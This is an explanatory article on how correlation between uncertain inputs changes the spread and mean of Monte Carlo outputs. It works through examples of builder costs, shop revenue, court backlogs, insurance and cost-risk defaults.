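# How correlation between uncertain inputs widens or narrows Monte Carlo output distributions

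## What a Monte Carlo model assumes about how its inputs move together

A Monte Carlo model is a calculation that a computer repeats many times, with new randomly drawn inputs each time, to estimate how uncertain the result is. The method dates from the 1940s. Engineers use it to estimate project costs, environmental regulators to estimate how much of a pollutant people take in, and forecasters to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. The modeller does not know the exact inputs but can describe which values are plausible, and how plausible, using probability distributions. The computer uses these to work out the distribution of the output.

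A Monte Carlo model needs the dependence between its inputs as well as their separate distributions, because the output depends on whether two inputs rise and fall together or one falls when the other rises. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, describe building a model as specifying the distribution of each input and then the dependence between them. They think the dependence may matter as much as the distributions, and that theorists and practitioners have given it much less attention.

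### A run with five draws

A builder wants to estimate the cost of a house using the model total = labour + materials, where both inputs are uncertain. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) sets out the procedure in its guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The modeller chooses the number of trials. For each trial, the computer draws one value of every input and calculates the output. It then sorts the outputs, and the modeller uses them to find an average, a measure of spread and an interval that holds, say, 95% of the results. A real run has many thousands of trials. Here are five, with invented costs in thousands of dollars.

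| Trial | Labour | Materials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

From lowest to highest, the totals are 65, 80, 100, 110 and 120, and their average is 95. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the outputs fall. The 50th percentile, or median, is the middle total, 100. In a run of 10,000 trials, the 95th percentile is about the 9,500th total in the sorted list.

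Rearranging the materials column while leaving the labour column alone changes which costs are paired, but not the numbers in either column. One arrangement pairs the lowest materials costs with the lowest labour costs and the highest with the highest. Another pairs the lowest materials costs with the highest labour costs and the highest with the lowest.

| Labour | Materials as drawn | Total | Materials high with high | Total | Materials high with low | Total |
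|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 110 | 40 | 110 | 25 | 95 |
| 50 | 30 | 80 | 25 | 75 | 40 | 90 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 140 | 20 | 100 |
| 40 | 25 | 65 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 120 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |

The average total is 95 in all three cases, but the range is 65 to 120 as drawn, 60 to 140 when high costs are paired with high, and 90 to 100 when high costs are paired with low. Someone who saw only the labour costs, or only the materials costs, could not tell the three runs apart.

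An input's marginal distribution is its distribution taken by itself. The joint distribution covers all the inputs at once, including how they move together. The three runs have the same marginals but different joint distributions. JCGM therefore instructs the modeller to assign a joint distribution, instead of separate ones, to any inputs that are not independent. Running more trials reduces the random error in the average (four times as many trials halve it), but it does not correct the error caused by pairing the inputs wrongly.

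Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, used reordering in practice, for a model of how radioactive material might escape from a store in bedded salt. They expected the hydraulic properties of the surrounding rock to be correlated with the time groundwater would take to reach the waste. Their method first draws every input independently. A separate table of scores, with one column per input, has the desired correlations. The computer then rearranges each input's draws to match the order of its scores, so the largest draw goes to the row with the largest score, and so on down. In a trial with 15 inputs and 100 draws of each, all 105 pairs of inputs ended up within 0.036 of their target correlations.

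*The Iman-Conover Method*, part of the manual for the aggregate software, gives a smaller example with four columns of 20 draws and prints every number. When each column is sorted from smallest to largest, the row totals run from 197,544 to 402,664. The method then reorders the numbers within each column so that the first two columns are closely correlated and the rest more loosely, which narrows the range of totals to between 206,893 and 372,092.

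### Measures of spread and of dependence

The builder's five trials are enough to define the statistics that matter here. Variance measures spread: take each value's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. Labour costs average 60 and lie 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 away from that, which gives a variance of 200. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 14.1, and has the same unit as the costs themselves. The materials costs happen to have the same variance and standard deviation. (Statisticians who estimate a variance from a sample usually divide by one less than the number of values. Dividing by five keeps the arithmetic simple and makes no difference to correlations.)

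Covariance applies the same idea to a pair of inputs. It multiplies their signed distances from their averages within each trial, then averages the products over all trials. In the high-with-high run, one trial pairs labour of 80 with materials of 60. These are 20 and 25 above their averages, so the product of the distances is +500. The covariance over all five trials is 190. In the high-with-low run it is −190, and in the run as drawn it is zero. It is exactly zero because the numbers are invented. Real independent draws usually give a small nonzero covariance, which tends to shrink as the number of trials grows.

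A covariance of 190 is hard to judge because its size depends on the units. The Pearson correlation, written ρ, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it always lies between −1 and 1. Here it is 190/200, or 0.95. It measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, and it is below 1 in the high-with-high run because materials costs rise in uneven steps while labour costs rise in even ones. Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation calculated after replacing each value with its rank, from 1 to 5, so the size of the steps doesn't affect it.

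| Pairing | Covariance | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Standard deviation of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 20.0 |
| High with high | 190 | 0.95 | 1 | 27.9 |
| High with low | −190 | −0.95 | −1 | 4.5 |

The last column follows from the covariance by an exact formula.

Dependence is broader than correlation and covers any relation that makes one input informative about another. It is positive if high values of one input tend to occur with high values of the other, and negative if they tend to occur with low values. Two inputs are independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. The probability that both fall in given ranges is then the product of the separate probabilities. Independent inputs have a correlation of zero, but inputs with zero correlation can still be dependent.

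At one extreme, perfect positive dependence means every input is an increasing function of one common variable, so all are high or low together. At the other, perfect negative dependence, which is possible between two inputs, means one is a decreasing function of the other. If labour and materials are independent, both land in the top fifth of their own distributions in one trial in 25. That rises to one in five under perfect positive dependence and falls to zero under perfect negative dependence.

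### Logarithms and the lognormal distribution

Many models multiply their inputs instead of adding them, and these models are easier to work with using logarithms. The natural logarithm of a product is the sum of the natural logarithms of its factors. For example, 2 × 5 = 10, and ln 2 + ln 5 ≈ 0.693 + 1.609 ≈ 2.303 ≈ ln 10. Similarly, the logarithm of a quotient is the difference of the logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, called log space, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 50 to 100.

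A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Modellers often use lognormals for quantities that cannot be negative and whose uncertainty is naturally expressed as a factor, such as "within a factor of two". The standard deviation of the logarithm, written σ, sets the width. If a lognormal quantity has a median of 5 and σ = 0.2, about two thirds of its draws lie within a factor of 1.22 of the median, between 4.1 and 6.1, and 95% lie between 3.4 and 7.4, an interval that extends further above the median than below it.

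Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies that quantity by a second lognormal one, with a median of 2 and σ = 0.1, and asks how often the product exceeds 14. With independent draws, it does so 6.5% of the time. Strong positive dependence could well double that figure, and strong negative dependence reduces it to practically zero.

A correlation can be calculated on the raw values or on their logarithms, and the two results generally differ. In the builder's high-with-high run, the Pearson correlation is 0.95 on raw costs and 0.97 on their logarithms. The rank correlation is 1 on both, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the costs.

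### Where dependence comes from

The usual origins are a shared cause, estimation from the same data, and a trade-off or constraint.

A building boom is a shared cause of both of the builder's costs because it raises wages and timber prices together. In measurement, the shared cause is often an instrument. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2008) gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors that are calibrated against the same standard resistor and then connected in series. The standard has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Any error in it shifts all ten calibrations in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the series is 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm. The guide also explains that the correlation between the inputs can be removed by adding their common influence as a separate input.

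Dependence through shared data is harder to see because it may lie in the estimates rather than in the quantities being estimated. If the builder works out both labour and materials from one measurement of the floor area, an error in that measurement moves both figures the same way. Shared data can also push errors in opposite directions. When an analyst fits a straight line to points that all lie to the right of the vertical axis, too steep a slope goes with too low an intercept. *Examples of evaluating measurement uncertainty*, a compendium of worked cases, warns that leaving out this covariance can grossly overstate the uncertainty of results later calculated from the line. In another of its cases, three laboratories measure the same thing equally well, and one laboratory's result is compared with the average of all three. Because that result is part of the average, treating the two as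 independent makes the variance of their difference twice as large as it should be.

Trade-offs and constraints mostly produce negative dependence. Prefabricated walls cost more to buy but take fewer hours to put up. When two activities share a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the other.

### What the software assumes

Simulation programs generally leave out correlation unless the user specifies it. According to Oracle's *Defining Correlations Between Assumptions*, a manual page for the program Crystal Ball, the software generates random numbers for each input without regard to the others, and the user has to define any correlations between pairs. Ferson reported in 1996 that independence was the default in most packages, including Crystal Ball and its competitor @Risk, and that several others could not simulate correlations at all. A user who enters a correlation also needs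 to know which coefficient the program uses. Crystal Ball uses rank correlation throughout, as Oracle notes, so an entry of 0.8 does not fix the Pearson correlation at 0.8.

Models that people write in their own code also tend to treat inputs as independent. The compendium on measurement uncertainty has a short program for the molar mass of phenol, which depends on the uncertain atomic masses of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. The program draws 100,000 values for each element in a separate line of code. Drawing the inputs separately makes them independent without any explicit instruction, so a modeller can easily make the assumption without noticing.

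In its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), the US Environmental Protection Agency requires analysts to discuss moderate to strong dependencies between inputs and to account for them. It considers this particularly important when the question concerns the high end of the output. Where data are lacking, it says, analysts should try a range of assumed dependencies and report how much the findings change. Ferson and colleagues found in 2004 that many risk analysts still assumed independence even where they knew it to be false, for reasons that included mathematical convenience, the lack of a ready alternative and laziness. They point out that this sometimes makes the spread of the output too large and sometimes too small.

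### Conservative and anticonservative assumptions

Whether such an error matters depends on which outcome the model's user wants to avoid. An assumption is conservative if it overstates the probability of that outcome and anticonservative if it understates it.

Suppose high labour costs actually go with high material costs, but the builder's model draws the two independently, as in the first table. If the builder's credit runs out at 130, the model gives a zero chance of an overrun when the true chance is one in five, so independence is anticonservative. For a builder with only 95 to spend, independence is conservative, because the model gives a three in five chance of exceeding 95 when the true chance is two in five. A contractor whose fee is a percentage of the total is concerned about a low total instead. The model gives a two in five chance of a total below 95 when the true chance is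 three in five, so independence is anticonservative for the contractor.

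## How correlation changes the spread of a sum

A little algebra gives the exact standard deviations of the builder's three totals, and it works for any model that adds or subtracts its inputs.

### The variance of a weighted sum

In each trial, the total's distance from its average is the labour cost's distance plus the materials cost's distance. Call the two distances x and y. The variance of the total is the average of (x + y)², which multiplies out to x² + y² + 2xy. Averaged over the trials, x² gives the variance of labour, y² gives the variance of materials, and xy gives their covariance. So:

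Var(total) = Var(labour) + Var(materials) + 2 × Cov(labour, materials)

When high costs are paired with high costs, the variance of the sum is 200 + 200 + 2 × 190 = 780, which gives a standard deviation of 27.9. When high costs are paired with low costs, the variance is 200 + 200 − 2 × 190 = 20, and the standard deviation falls to 4.5.

Many models multiply each input by a fixed number, its weight, before adding. A subtracted input has a weight of −1, and in an average of n inputs each has a weight of 1/n. For an output T = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ, the same multiplication gives:

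Var(T) = Σ aᵢ²sᵢ² + 2 Σ aᵢaⱼρᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of input i and ρᵢⱼ is the Pearson correlation between inputs i and j, both calculated from raw values (σ is reserved for logarithms). The first sum runs over the inputs, and the second adds the covariance terms for all pairs of inputs. If the inputs are independent, the covariance terms are zero and only the first sum remains. The formula holds for marginal distributions of any shape, as long as their variances are finite.

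Correlation does not change the mean of a sum. The distances x and y each average zero, so x + y does too, however the draws are paired. But correlation does change the percentiles. In an airframe production example from the US Government Accountability Office's 2020 *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, adding a 90% correlation between related cost elements raised the median only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million. GAO explains that without the correlation, a trial can draw a high cost for one element and a low cost for another, which then cancel, even though both depend on the same contractor's productivity. Ignoring the correlation therefore makes little difference to an agency that budgets at the median, but an agency that budgets at the 80th percentile will set aside too little.

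### Which pairs widen the output

Standard deviations are never negative, so the sign of a covariance term depends only on aᵢ, aⱼ and ρᵢⱼ. Correlation between two inputs widens the output if the product of their weights and correlation is positive, and narrows it if that product is negative. Positive correlation therefore widens a sum and narrows a difference. The National Academies' *Functions of Random Variables*, an appendix on Monte Carlo simulation, gives this result for two inputs.

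Suppose the builder wants to know how much more the labour will cost than the materials. Pairing high labour costs with high material costs, which made the total most uncertain, makes this difference least uncertain. The difference stays between 20 and 30 in all five trials, but it ranges from −20 to 60 when high costs are paired with low ones. The average difference is 25 either way.

When a model both adds and subtracts inputs, positive correlations can either widen or narrow the output. Take profit = sale price − labour − materials, where each input has a standard deviation of 10 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Labour and materials both have a weight of −1, so the product of their weights is +1 and their correlation widens the profit distribution. Price has the opposite sign to both costs, so its correlations with them narrow it. If the inputs were independent, the variance would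 be 300 and the standard deviation 17.3. The three covariance terms are +100, −100 and −100, which reduces the variance to 200 and the standard deviation to 14.1. A modeller who included only the correlation between the two costs would get a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20, a larger error than assuming independence throughout.

The size of a covariance term depends on both standard deviations, so correlation matters most when both inputs have large standard deviations. If two added inputs each have a standard deviation of 10, going from independence to a correlation of 1 raises the standard deviation of their sum by 41%. If the standard deviations are 10 and 1, the increase is 9%.

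### Many inputs with the same correlation

A cost estimate may have a hundred lines, which makes 4,950 pairs. To see what happens as inputs accumulate, suppose that all n inputs have a weight of 1 and the same standard deviation s, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. There are n variances of s² each and n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which contributes 2ρs². Adding them up gives:

Var(sum) = ns² + n(n − 1)ρs² = ns² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

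Under independence the variance is ns². Correlation therefore multiplies the standard deviation of the sum by √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). An appendix to *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debate between AI models, derives the same expression for an average. It also points out that the correlations need not be equal, because ρ can stand for the average correlation over all pairs. This requires the inputs to have equal variances.

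| Inputs (n) | Correlation (ρ) | 1 + (n − 1)ρ | Standard deviation of the sum, relative to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.70 | 1.92 times |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 2.44 times |
| 10 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.32 times |

If ten inputs each have a standard deviation of 10, their sum has a standard deviation of 31.6 when they are independent, 60.8 when every pair has a correlation of ρ = 0.3, and 10 when every pair has ρ = −0.1. The correlation in the second row is one-sixth as strong as in the first, but it widens the sum more because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. The errors of the ten resistors calibrated against one standard have the maximum correlation of 1, so the standard deviation of their sum is √10 times what it would be under independence.

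Cost analysts usually turn the formula round and ask how much of the true standard deviation an estimate misses if it assumes independence. The answer is 1 − 1/√(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, works it out for estimates with 100 elements and reproduces a 1999 chart by the cost analyst Steve Book for 10 to 1,000 elements. The formula gives these shortfalls:

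| True correlation | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% | 59% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 78% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 86% | 96% |
| 1 | 68% | 90% | 97% |

With 100 inputs, ignoring a true correlation of 0.2 causes most of the shortfall in the standard deviation that ignoring a correlation of 1 would cause. Book therefore recommended 0.2 as a default for elements whose correlation is unknown. GAO notes that a handbook from the Department of Defense and NASA uses 0.3. Smart objects that a default of 0.2 still misses 41% of the standard deviation if the true correlation is 0.6. He treats every true correlation from 0 to 1 as equally likely and looks for the default with the smallest expected error. For very large estimates, that default is 0.25 if he measures error as a percentage of the true standard deviation, 0.63 as a percentage of the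 assumed one, and 0.5 as the plain difference between the two. The best default therefore depends on how error is measured, but zero is a poor choice for a long list of costs that tend to rise together.

The formula also explains why budgeting each programme in a portfolio at its own 80th percentile can put the portfolio's total budget above its 95th, a research finding that GAO mentions. If four equally uncertain programmes have jointly normal costs, the 80th percentile of each is 0.84 standard deviations above its average, so the four budgets together exceed the average total by 3.37 times the standard deviation of one programme. If the programmes are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only twice that of one programme, which puts the combined budget at about the 95th percentile. With a correlation of 0.3 the combined budget is at about the 89th percentile, and it falls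 to the 80th only with a correlation of 1.

### Why averaging stops helping

People often average several estimates in the hope that their errors will cancel. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which gives:

Var(average) = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term in the brackets shrinks as n grows, but the first does not change. If ρ is positive, the variance of the average cannot fall below ρs², however many inputs are averaged. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the average is 0.61 times that of a single input for ten inputs, and 0.55 times for a million.

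Each input can be split into a part that all the inputs share, with variance ρs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging partly cancels the separate parts but leaves the shared part unchanged, because it is the same in every input.

The average of n equally correlated inputs is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Ten inputs with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more inputs with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 3.3. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit of 1/ρ on the value of consulting more equally correlated experts.

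In practice, correlation can severely limit the benefit of averaging. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 language models to estimate 529 quantities of the kind a person might work out with a rough calculation, and averaged up to thirty answers from the same model on a logarithmic scale. Across the questions, the log errors of two answers from the same model had a typical correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question.

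On any single question, the model's thirty answers scattered independently around its typical answer. But that typical answer was wrong, so all thirty shared the error. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them would be worth about 1.7 independent answers, which is more than thirty answers from the same model would be worth.

### How negative a common correlation can be

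The variance of a sum cannot be negative, so 1 + (n − 1)ρ cannot be either, which means that a correlation ρ shared by all pairs of n inputs cannot be below −1/(n − 1). Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, derive the same limit in terms of the average covariance and conclude that the average covariance of a large enough group of inputs cannot be much below zero.

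| Inputs (n) | Lowest possible common correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −0.111 |
| 100 | −0.0101 |

There is a limit to how strongly a group of inputs can all be negatively correlated with one another. If labour costs and design fees each tend to be high when materials costs are low, then labour costs and design fees also tend to be high together. A modeller might enter a correlation of −0.2 between every pair of ten inputs, but no joint distribution has those correlations.

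The correlation of −0.1 used earlier for ten inputs is thus close to the lowest possible value, −1/9. At that limit, the sum is constant, as when ten activities share a fixed budget on equal terms.

The limit applies to the average correlation over all pairs, so individual pairs can be strongly negatively correlated. For example, 100 inputs could be split into 50 pairs, with a correlation of −1 within each pair and 0 between inputs in different pairs. The average over all 4,950 possible pairs is then −50/4,950, or −1/99, which is the lowest value possible.

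Positive correlation has no such limit, because any number of inputs can all have a correlation of 1 with each other. In *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation*, Wang and Wang (2018) compare how fast the variance of a sum of n inputs grows. It grows in proportion to n under independence and to n² under perfect positive dependence, but need not grow at all under the most negative dependence. They construct inputs whose high and low draws offset each other so closely that, if every input lies between 10 and 50, the sum stays within 40 of its average however many inputs there are. Negative dependence can at most remove the standard deviation that independence would give, while positive dependence can multiply it by up to √n, which grows with the number of inputs.

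In a model with many inputs, negative correlation can dominate only if the inputs have a special structure, such as a fixed total or matched pairs, whereas positive correlation can dominate if just one influence slightly affects most of the inputs.

### Correlations too small to notice

Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, call small positive correlations of this kind micro-correlations. Their example is fires in Australia and floods in California, which few people would think are related, although the El Niño climate pattern links them. They warn that aggregation amplifies such correlations. If two insurers each hold a hundred policies that look unrelated, their total losses may still rise and fall together.

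The size of the effect follows from the variance formula. Take two separate groups of n inputs, all with standard deviation s and with correlation ρ between every pair, within the groups and across them. There are n² ways to pick one input from each group, and each contributes a covariance of ρs², so the covariance of the two sums is n²ρs². Each sum has a variance of ns²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation between the sums:

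nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ between any two inputs is 0.05, two sums of ten different inputs each have a correlation of 0.34, and two sums of a hundred have a correlation of 0.84. Adding a hundred inputs multiplies the standard deviation of their shared part by 100 but that of their separate parts by only 10, so the shared part accounts for most of the sum's variance.

Kousky and Cooke measured how adding counties together affects the correlation between their flood losses, using claims on the US National Flood Insurance Program by county and year from 1980 to 2006. They divided the claims by personal income in each county so that growth in the property at risk would not create a false correlation. Across 500 random pairs of counties, the correlation between yearly claims averaged 0.04, and 91% of the correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. They then correlated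 the total claims of 100 random counties with the total for 100 others. Over 500 repetitions the average correlation was 0.23, and for totals of 500 counties it was 0.71. As a check, they replaced each county's claims with independent random numbers, and adding counties together then made practically no difference to the correlation.

The correlation between totals rises as more counties are added, as the formula predicts, but more slowly. With ρ = 0.04, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.81 between totals of 100 counties and 0.95 between totals of 500, but the observed values are 0.23 and 0.71. This is probably because the counties have very unequal variances. The exact formula replaces ρ with the average covariance divided by the average variance, and a few counties with enormous floods can raise the average variance a great deal without adding much covariance. The observed correlations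 correspond to a ratio of only 0.003 to 0.005. Kousky and Cooke also find signs that flood losses have infinite variance, in which case the formula does not strictly apply. Crop insurance payments, which have milder extremes, fit the formula better. Cooke and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.13 between single counties and 0.88 between totals of 100, where the formula gives 0.94.

Micro-correlations are seldom detectable in data on single pairs of inputs. With 27 yearly values per county, Kousky and Cooke could distinguish a correlation from zero only if it was at least about 0.37. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 would take roughly 1,500 values, but one that small can make the standard deviation of a hundred-input sum 2.44 times as large as it would be if the inputs were independent. A modeller who finds no significant correlation between individual inputs therefore has little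 reason to assume independence in a long sum. Correlating subtotals, as Kousky and Cooke did, is a more sensitive test.

Kousky and Cooke also calculate what an insurer would have to charge to keep its chance of insolvency to 0.5% if it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, it must charge 1.26 times the expected loss. A correlation of 0.001 between every pair of policies raises that to 1.85 times, and a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 3.58 times. In their simple model of cautious homeowners, nobody would buy insurance at 3.58 times the expected loss. The calculation treats total losses as normally distributed. The price could be higher still if the calculation allowed for tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to occur together.

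## How correlation changes the spread of a product or quotient

The formula for sums also covers products, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Suppose a new shop forecasts its first-year revenue as customers × spending per customer. Correlation between the logarithms of these two factors widens or narrows the spread of the logarithm of revenue exactly as correlation between two costs widens or narrows the spread of their total. The effect on revenue in dollars can be much larger, because adding a fixed amount to the logarithm multiplies revenue by a fixed factor.

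### The variance formula in log space

Take an output that multiplies powers of positive inputs, Y = X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … × Xₙ^aₙ. An ordinary factor has an exponent of 1, a squared factor has 2, and a divisor has −1. Taking logarithms gives ln Y = a₁ ln X₁ + a₂ ln X₂ + … + aₙ ln Xₙ, so the exponents become the weights of a sum:

Var(ln Y) = Σ aᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ aᵢaⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

Here σᵢ is the log standard deviation of input i, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the logarithms of inputs i and j, and the second sum runs over all pairs. The formula is exact for any positive inputs whose logarithms have finite variances. Calculating percentiles from it requires a further assumption, usually that the logarithms are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normal. The output is then lognormal.

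In the shop's forecast, the median number of customers is 1,000 and median spending per customer is $100. The owner is very unsure of both, and puts the 95th percentile of each at ten times its median. The logarithm of each factor is normally distributed, so its 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, and that standard deviation is σ = ln 10/1.645 = 1.40. If the logarithms have correlation ρ, the log standard deviation of revenue is σ√(2 + 2ρ), so the 95th percentile of revenue is 10^√(2 + 2ρ) times its median.

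| Log correlation (ρ) | 5th percentile of revenue | Median | 95th percentile | 95th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1.0 million | 10 |
| 0 | $3,900 | $100,000 | $2.6 million | 26 |
| 0.5 | $1,900 | $100,000 | $5.4 million | 54 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million | 100 |

A log correlation of 0.5 could arise if a popular shop both attracts more people and sells more to each, and a negative one if higher prices drive customers away. At −1, the variations in the two inputs cancel completely, and revenue is $100,000 in every trial. The median is the same at every correlation, because correlation does not change the mean of a sum of logarithms, and a normal distribution's mean equals its median. If the logarithms are not jointly normal, correlation can change the median but not the geometric mean (the exponential of the average logarithm).

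A correlation of 1 adds 41% to the standard deviation of a sum of two equally uncertain inputs. Here that increase applies to the logarithm of revenue, so it raises the ratio of revenue's 95th percentile to its median from 26 to 100. If the 95th percentile of each factor were only 1.1 times its median, the ratio for revenue would rise from 1.14 to 1.21. Correlation therefore matters little when the modeller knows the factors to within 10%, but a great deal when they are known only to within a factor of ten.

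Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty and Estimating the Population*, used error-propagation formulas to look for rules of thumb about when a risk analyst can safely ignore a correlation between normal or lognormal inputs. One such rule is that the correlation matters little when either σ is small, because the covariance term is then small too. Suppose the owner knew spending much better, with a 95th percentile only 1.26 times the median. The 95th percentile of revenue would then be 10.1 times its median under independence and 12.6 times with a log correlation of 1, so even the strongest positive correlation would raise the 95th percentile by only a quarter.

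The formula also accounts for Ferson's example of two lognormal quantities whose product may exceed 14. Under independence, the log standard deviation of the product is 0.22, which gives a 6.6% chance of exceeding 14. A log correlation of 1 raises the standard deviation to 0.3 and the chance to 13%, while a log correlation of −1 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.04%. These probabilities are in line with Ferson's results.

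### Quotients

Dividing by an input gives it an exponent of −1, which reverses the sign of its covariance terms with the inputs in the numerator:

Var(ln(X₁/X₂)) = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

A court might estimate the months needed to clear a backlog as cases waiting ÷ cases cleared per month. AI timeline models often have the same form, with the progress still needed divided by a rate of progress. If both of the court's inputs are as uncertain as the shop's, the 95th percentile of the waiting time is 10^√(2 − 2ρ) times its median. This multiple falls from 54 at a log correlation of −0.5 to 26 at zero, 10 at 0.5 and 1 at a log correlation of 1.

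Whether the backlog and the clearance rate are positively or negatively correlated depends on why the backlog is uncertain. If the court hires more judges when more cases arrive, large backlogs occur with high clearance rates, and the waiting time is less uncertain than it would be if the two were independent. If the backlog is large because the cases are unusually hard, large backlogs occur with low clearance rates, and the waiting time is more uncertain.

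A model with several factors can contain some pairs whose correlation widens the output and others whose correlation narrows it. Suppose the court instead calculates cases × hours per case ÷ hours of court time per month, with σ = 1.40 for every input and a log correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The three variances sum to 3σ². The pair in the numerator adds σ², and the two pairs that include the divisor each subtract σ², which leaves 2σ². The 95th percentile of the waiting time is 26 times its median, compared with 54 times under independence. Including only the correlation in the numerator would give 100 times the median, so, as with the builder's profit, including only some of the correlations causes a larger error than assuming independence.

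### Multiplying the ends of ranges

People who work without a simulation often multiply all the low estimates to get a low answer and all the high estimates to get a high one. This exaggerates the range when the factors are independent. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, gives an example with three independent lognormal factors, each as uncertain as the shop's two, with a 95th percentile 100 times its 5th. This method makes the high answer a million times the low one, but the correct ratio is 100^√3, or about 2,900. Grilo notes that the method would make sense only if the factors were perfectly or very highly correlated.

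Between those cases, if n factors each have a log standard deviation of σ and every pair has the same log correlation ρ, their product has a log standard deviation of σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). With ρ = 0.5, the ratio in Grilo's example is about 79,000. Multiplying the ends overstates that ratio by a factor of 13, and assuming independence understates it by a factor of 27.

Regulators have faced the same problem in risk assessments that multiply several cautious values. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) explains that multiplying the same upper percentile of several independent factors gives a higher percentile of the risk. The gap depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainties, and the percentile chosen. For the shop, multiplying the two 95th percentiles gives $10 million, which is the 99th percentile of revenue under independence, the 97th at a log correlation of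 0.5, and the 95th only at a log correlation of 1.

The gap grows quickly with the number of factors. If ten equally uncertain factors are independent, the chance that their product exceeds the product of their 95th percentiles is about one in ten million. If the logs of every pair of factors have a correlation of 0.3, the chance is about one in 290. Replacing multiplied upper percentiles with a simulation that treats the factors as independent removes the excess caution, but overcorrects if the factors are positively correlated.

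### Why the mean of a product moves

Correlation doesn't change the mean of a sum, but it does change the mean of a product. For example, if the first of the builder's two columns of five numbers is hours of work and the second is an hourly wage, each trial multiplies the two to give a wage bill. The averages are still 60 hours and $35. The average bill is $2,100 with the numbers paired as drawn, $2,290 with high paired with high, and $1,910 with high paired with low.

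The differences of +190 and −190 are the covariances. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two averages, and let x and y be the distances from them in one trial. The bill in that trial is:

(m₁ + x)(m₂ + y) = m₁m₂ + m₁y + m₂x + xy

Over all trials, x and y each average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear, while xy averages to the covariance. The mean of a product of two inputs is therefore the product of their means plus the covariance of their raw values. The sum of the inputs has no xy term, so covariance affects its variance but not its mean.

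For lognormal factors the shift can be very large. *Separate Universe calibration of the dependence of halo bias on cosmic web* (2020), a paper on cosmology, derives the mean of the product of two correlated lognormals in an appendix. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the means of the two logarithms, it is:

exp(μ₁ + μ₂) × exp(½(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂))

The first part is the median of the product. The second is the ratio of the mean to the median, and its exponent is half the variance of ln Y. Anything that widens the distribution in log space therefore raises the mean of the product.

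| Log correlation (ρ) | Median revenue | Mean revenue | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $100,000 | $270,000 | 2.7 |
| 0 | $100,000 | $710,000 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | $1.9 million | 19 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $5.0 million | 50 |

If the true log correlation is 0.5 and the owner's model draws the factors independently, the model gives the correct median but understates the mean by a factor of 2.7. That error would matter to an investor who holds stakes in many such shops and is paid a share of their total revenue, but not to someone asking whether the shop is more likely than not to take in $100,000.

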